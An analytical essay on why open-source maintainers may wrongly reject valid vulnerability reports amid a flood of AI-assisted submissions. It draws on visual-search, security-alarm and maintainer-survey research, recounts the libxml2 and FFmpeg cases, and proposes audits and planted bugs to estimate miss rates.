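People who rarely see a target appear to want more evidence before they report one, and to give up sooner when they haven't found anything (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). Some misses are also slips from answering too fast, since people allowed to correct their last answer can catch their own mistakes.

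People are more likely to miss items that rarely appear, and this effect can be larger outside the laboratory. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts also miss rare targets. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at around 20% to 30% and suggests that rarity might account for about half of the missed cancers.

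The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

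### Analysts who watch security alarms

Analysts in large organisations' security operations centres watch for signs of an attack on the network and decide which alarms to investigate. In 2013, a detection tool at the American retailer Target flagged malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

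Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) use this case to introduce their study of such analysts, *99% False Positives*. They surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. They then interviewed 21 people from seven centres.

Most of the supposed false positives were what analysts call benign triggers. The tool had correctly detected, for example, an outdated version of Java, but the organisation had a reason to keep it, such as an old system that depended on it. Open-source maintainers face a similar situation when a report describes a real bug that isn't a vulnerability. Calling these alarms false makes a tool look less accurate than it is, and may teach people to distrust accurate alarms.

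Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking alarms is tedious and can lead analysts to burn out and eventually stop reacting. This is plausible, but the evidence is analysts' own accounts of their work, which don't show how many attacks they missed. The researchers also recruited participants through senior managers, who may not have passed the invitation to their most dissatisfied staff.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a small experiment in which 12 employees of one security operations centre were shown real alarms from their own network. They correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but could hardly ever give a correct justification. If maintainers are similar, a project can't tell whether a rejection was right just by reading the reason given for it.

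### How far these results apply to bug reports

Reading bug reports resembles these tasks in some ways. Most reports may be false alarms, and the reviewer has to decide when to stop looking. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a report usually never finds out.

Miss rates from visual search are weak evidence of how often a maintainer who has properly investigated a bug report gets it wrong. Someone searching an image has seconds and doesn't know where the target might be. A bug report names a file and a fault, and it may include a reproducer. The maintainer can spend hours on it, ask the reporter questions and consult colleagues who know other parts of the code.

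The experiments are more relevant to the first few minutes, when a maintainer decides whether a report deserves hours of work. In 2025, only about 5% of curl's reports described vulnerabilities, so a maintainer had good reason to expect the next one to be worthless. By the spring of 2026, more than half described a real bug, so rarity should have been much less of a problem. But serious flaws are still very rare. If rarity affects maintainers as it affects searchers, the bigger risk now is that they mistake a dangerous bug for a minor one, rather than overlook a bug.

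Overloaded reviewers may lean towards whichever verdict is quicker, which isn't always rejection. Patent examiners with less time per application granted more patents, probably because they have to find a reason to refuse one. For a security report, rejection is usually the verdict that ends the work.

Cox's poster also discusses a different effect, in which people widen their definition of a target as clear examples become rarer. If the reverse holds, a flood of borderline vulnerabilities could make reviewers narrow their definition without noticing. curl's team narrowed its definition in 2026, but openly and with reasons, so there is no need to assume an unconscious effect.

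### Valid reports rejected as slop

Well-documented cases of a project rejecting a valid vulnerability report as slop are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from code changes collected by Raskin and colleagues. Projects merged 11 of the changes that their maintainers had marked as slop, and closed another 12 because newer changes had replaced them, sometimes reusing part of the original. About 1% of the flagged changes therefore contained something the project wanted. The true share could be higher, because nobody tested the rest.

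For 117 of the changes, the maintainer's only stated reason for rejection was that they looked AI-made. That reason doesn't show whether the code worked, although rejecting them would still follow the rules in a project that bans AI contributions.

Only 4.1% of the authors protested, which Raskin and colleagues consider partly reassuring. The reassurance is weak because half of the authors had only one flagged change, and some may have moved on without reading the reply. A protest also doesn't prove that the flag was wrong, since people whose code was bad can protest too.

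Wrongly rejecting a bug report also does more harm than wrongly rejecting a proposed fix. Two-thirds of the flagged changes linked to an existing issue, so the problem usually stayed on record after the project rejected the fix. A team that rejects a vulnerability report may be discarding the only record of the flaw.

Bad reports can make maintainers suspicious of good ones. Two of the 17 maintainers Ayala and colleagues interviewed said poor reports made them doubt whether bounty reports were legitimate. False warnings had the same effect on Coverity's customers, some of whom went on to dismiss correct warnings.

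### Why projects rarely count their misses

Wrongly accepted reports tend to be discovered because somebody has to act on them. For example, a flaw reported in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML, received a CVE that was later withdrawn. According to the record on vuln.today, the issue was "later deemed not valid".

A wrongly rejected report creates no further work, so nobody has a reason to reopen it. If an attacker later uses the flaw or someone else reports it, a maintainer would still have to search the old rejections to learn that the team had already seen it. Maintainers know they can be wrong. In *Release of libxml2 2.9.13*, a message about a February 2022 release, a libxml2 developer explained why one flaw seemed hard to exploit, then added that resources for judging such things were limited and that "it's always possible that I missed something".

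The number a project needs is its miss rate:

*miss rate = valid reports rejected ÷ all valid reports received*

The miss rate is the share of valid reports that reviewers reject. It differs from the share of rejections that were wrong, which can be very small even when reviewers miss many valid reports. Suppose a project gets 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and its reviewers reject 15 of the valid reports and all 950 invalid ones. The miss rate is 30%, but more than 98% of the 965 rejections were correct.

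### Auditing rejections and planting known bugs

The most direct way to find valid reports that reviewers wrongly rejected is to give a random sample of rejected reports to someone who hasn't seen the verdicts. Some accepted reports should be mixed in so that the second reviewer can't assume they're all bad.

In the example above, an audit of 40 rejections would have a 53% chance of finding no mistakes. If 550 of the 1,000 reports were valid and the team again missed 30% of them, about 27% of its rejections would be wrong, and the same audit would find about 11 mistakes. Random audits therefore work much better now, when many reports are accurate, than they would have in 2025.

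Auditing 40 reports at an hour and a half each takes 60 hours, which is a lot to ask of people who are already behind. A project could first have software rerun every reproducer that came with a rejected report, and have a language model reread the rejected reports that came without one. A person would then check only the cases where the result differed from the team's decision. This would take less time but would miss any mistakes that both the model and the reviewers make.

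When valid reports are rare, it's more efficient to plant some. A team that scans its own code could have one member confirm 20 new bugs and report them through the normal inbox under an ordinary name. The bugs have to be new because a maintainer would see that old ones no longer exist. If the other members reject six of the reports, the estimated miss rate is 30%, although with so few reports anything from about 12% to 54% is plausible. Little of the effort is wasted, since the project has to fix the bugs anyway.

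The reviewers would have to agree to such a test in advance, or it could damage trust within a small team. If they reject a planted report, somebody has to make sure the bug still gets fixed. The test could also make the team look better than it is, because reviewers who know it is running may read more carefully. The visual search experiments suggest another reason the results could be too favorable, since people found more rare targets after a burst of common ones with feedback.

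Checking duplicates takes less work. Whenever a team confirms a flaw, it can search its earlier rejections for reports of the same flaw. If 30 confirmed flaws each had an earlier report and the team had rejected three of those reports, that would suggest a miss rate of 10% for flaws that several people find. This check can't measure the miss rate for flaws that only one person ever reports. Outsiders could run it on curl, which publishes the reports it rejects.

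### The Linux Foundation's survey of maintainers

It is easier to ask reviewers about exhaustion than about reports they missed. On 20 October 2026, the non-profit Linux Foundation released a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers on how generative AI affects their work. Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* summarises the results, and Rudra's *Red Hat Funded a Report* (2026) gives more detail. In the survey, large projects are those with more than 50 contributors.

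| Maintainers' answers | All projects | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Receive more contributions | 59% | 69% |
| Estimated share of proposed code changes that are AI slop | 25% | 31% |
| Say reviews take longer | – | 64% |
| Concerned about burnout | – | 63% |
| Concerned about the quality of contributions | – | 60% |

The "all projects" column includes the large projects, so the gap between large and small ones must be wider than the table suggests. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that code quality was still the main worry in smaller projects. Larger projects have more people to share the work, but evidently they also attract more of it.

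The slop figures are estimates by 111 respondents, not counts. The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* recruited respondents through newsletters, social media and partners such as Red Hat, and offered them a discount on training courses. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to spend the 15 to 20 minutes it took to complete.

Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, writes that in large projects burnout "has displaced code quality as the primary concern". The survey figures can't support that. A random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine points, and probably fewer than 111 answered for large projects, so the gap between 63% for burnout and 60% for code quality could easily be chance. One survey also can't show that the order has changed, and people can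 be concerned about burnout without being burnt out.

Respondents who use AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%, which seems to conflict with the 64% who said reviews take longer. Both could be true if AI speeds up each step but contributions have become harder to judge. Carter mentions submissions that look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the project's design.

People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves. In a randomised trial by METR with 16 experienced maintainers, cited in slides on Stormy's Corner, AI made the work 19% slower, although experts had predicted it would be 39% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but an error that large is a reason to prefer recorded hours to estimates.

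The survey is also mostly about proposed code changes. A maintainer can leave one unread for a month without putting users at risk, which isn't true of a vulnerability report.

### Pressure from people who report bugs

In early 2024, before the flood of AI-assisted security reports, Ayala and colleagues asked maintainers about security reports specifically. First, 51 maintainers listed the difficulties of handling bounty reports. Then 90 maintainers, including some from the first group, rated how important each difficulty was. The table shows five of the twelve.

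| Difficulty | Maintainers who listed it, of 51 | Rank by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters focused on money or CVEs | 12 | 1 |
| Pressure to review quickly | 12 | 2 |
| Low-quality reports or spam | 22 | 5 |
| Time taken | 10 | 9 |
| Duplicates | 6 | 11 |

Maintainers listed bad reports most often as a difficulty, but they considered the behaviour of the people sending them more important and ranked the time spent near the bottom. Counting hours would therefore have missed much of what troubled them.

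In the interviews, three of the 17 maintainers described reporters as pushy and two had felt threatened. After receiving a report, one wondered, "could the reporter be tempted to disclose or exploit the vulnerability" if no answer came at once. Most had no bad experiences with the disclosure process itself.

These results probably understate the strain. The researchers contacted only maintainers who had confirmed vulnerabilities through a bounty programme, so anyone who had given up on such reports was less likely to take part. The ranking of problems may also have changed, since duplicates seemed almost trivial in 2024 but were a daily problem for the kernel's security team two years later.

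### How libxml2 lost its maintainer

Apple, Google and Microsoft use libxml2 in their products. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes how the library came to depend on one unpaid volunteer, Nick Wellnhofer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Wellnhofer steps down because income from Google's bug bounties and other programmes is drying up |
| January 2022 | He returns for the year after a donation from Google |
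| 7 May 2025 | A researcher at a security company files three security reports |
| 8 May 2025 | Wellnhofer ends embargoes and gives up libxslt, a related library |
| 16 June 2025 | Five libxml2 flaws are public before fixes exist |
| 11 July 2025 | Two of three unfixed libxslt flaws are public |
| December 2025 | libxml2's security notice describes the project as maintained again |

Wellnhofer was spending several hours a week on security reports. One of the three reports in May described a type of crash that he had already fixed about 100 times and didn't consider critical to security. The researcher who reported it asked for a CVE number and a date for the fix but didn't supply a patch.

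Under the new policy, libxml2 would treat security flaws like any other bug, making them public at once and fixing them when someone had time. Wellnhofer hoped this would lead other people to help. Catanzaro, the GNOME developer, worried that attackers would use the flaws first. Coopersmith announced the first five to a security mailing list in *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2* (2025).

Ending embargoes reduced the pressure on Wellnhofer but did not give libxml2 more maintainers, and he said there were no candidates to take over. libxslt had nobody to fix its flaws but kept receiving reports. In *Security issues in libxslt*, a GNOME developer appealed for a new maintainer because two flaws had disclosure deadlines in July. A third soon followed, with a deadline in August.

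libxml2 did recover to some extent. A message by Momjian, in *libxml2 video about its abandonment*, quotes the December notice, which removed the word "unmaintained" and told users that the developers are volunteers who work on the issues they want.

### Volume, unpaid work and hostile exchanges

libxml2 had four open security reports when Wellnhofer changed the policy, fewer than curl later received in an ordinary week, so the number of reports doesn't explain what happened. Spending several hours a week on reports would be a small part of a paid job, but it may take all the time a volunteer has.

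Money clearly mattered. Wellnhofer stopped work on libxml2 when funding ran out in 2021 and came back when Google donated $10,000. That donation was almost all of the $11,000 the project had received by June 2025, when a PostgreSQL developer put its regular income at about $50 a month (Momjian 2025, *libxml2 author overwhelmed with security requests*).

The tone of the exchanges mattered too, although it's hard to separate from the lack of pay. A request for a patch date is ordinary between two companies, but Brockmeier described a report containing one as another demand on an unpaid maintainer's time. Wellnhofer complained of researchers "breathing down the necks of volunteers" and accused big technology companies of promoting security "best practices" to make maintainers work for free.

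FFmpeg, a largely volunteer project whose code plays audio and video in many programs, had a similar dispute with Google in the autumn of 2025. Google's AI had found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for a video format from a 1990s computer game. FFmpeg's developers fixed it but complained in public that a company of Google's size should send patches or money along with its reports. Such a flaw can be dangerous even in an old format, because an attacker can send a victim a file in any format that the program will open. But the complaint was about who should do the repair, and it would have applied even to a single, correct report.

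curl shows that volume can also be enough on its own. Stenberg has a full-time income from the project, yet the July pause brought him and his teammates relief although nobody's pay had changed.

Maintainers were also exhausted before the flood of AI reports. According to the slides on Stormy's Corner, under the heading "The Pre-Existing Condition", 60% of maintainers are unpaid, 60% consider quitting and 44% cite burnout. These totals can't show which cause of exhaustion matters most, because unpaid maintainers may also have the fewest colleagues and receive the least polite messages.

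A foundation that can fund only some projects could learn more by choosing among suitable applicants at random, then comparing how many maintainers stayed and how quickly they answered reports in funded and unfunded projects. Within one project, reviewers could record each week how many hours they worked, how many reports they handled and whether anyone threatened or harassed them. If people mostly stop answering after hostile exchanges rather than after busy weeks, a better filter for reports won't keep them.

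The remedy depends on the cause. Filters and pauses reduce volume, but they would have done little for Wellnhofer, who had only a handful of reports. To ease the pressure on maintainers, the developer Mike Hoye proposed that projects publish maintenance terms that promise no response times and state that "access to code is no promise of access to people". This costs nothing and may make it easier for a volunteer to say no. The flaws still go unfixed unless a company that depends on the software pays somebody to repair them.
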